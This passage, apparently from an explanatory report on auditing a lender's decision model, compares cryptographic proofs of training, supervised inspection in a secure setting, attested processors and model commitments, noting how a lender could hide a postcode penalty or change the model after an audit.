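Other proofs concern the model as a whole. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a system that takes 41 to 59 seconds to produce a certificate about the outcome of a language model's training, which an auditor can check in less than half a second. These timings come from artificial inputs. The system can also support audits of fairness, safety and whether particular data was in the training set. Like a published error rate, a fairness certificate covers only the groups chosen for it.

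### Inspection in a secure setting

An auditor can look for problems that nobody thought to cover with a proof. In a secure setting, she works on the lender's computers and can run the model, read its weights and examine past decisions, but she can't take any of this away. Someone checks her results for personal data and trade secrets before they leave. Research centres that hold confidential records use similar arrangements. The software that Allana and colleagues used for their membership attacks on random forests was developed to test models before they leave such centres.

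This auditor would soon find the secret postcode penalty. But if the lender decides what the auditor can take out of the room, the lender can remove embarrassing findings along with real secrets.

Special processors that sign a record of the program they have run could reduce the need to trust the company. Song objects that users have to trust the chip maker's keys and software instead, and that the method ties a company to particular chips.

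Inspection and cryptography are more useful together. An auditor sees the model only on the day she visits, and Yadav and colleagues warn that a company can change it afterwards. If the lender has published a cryptographic commitment to its model, the auditor can confirm that it matches the model she inspected, and each applicant can later receive a proof that the lender used the same model to decide their application. An applicant refused because of his postcode would then know that an auditor had examined the model, but he would still need the auditor or the lender to tell him about the postcode rule before he could object to it.
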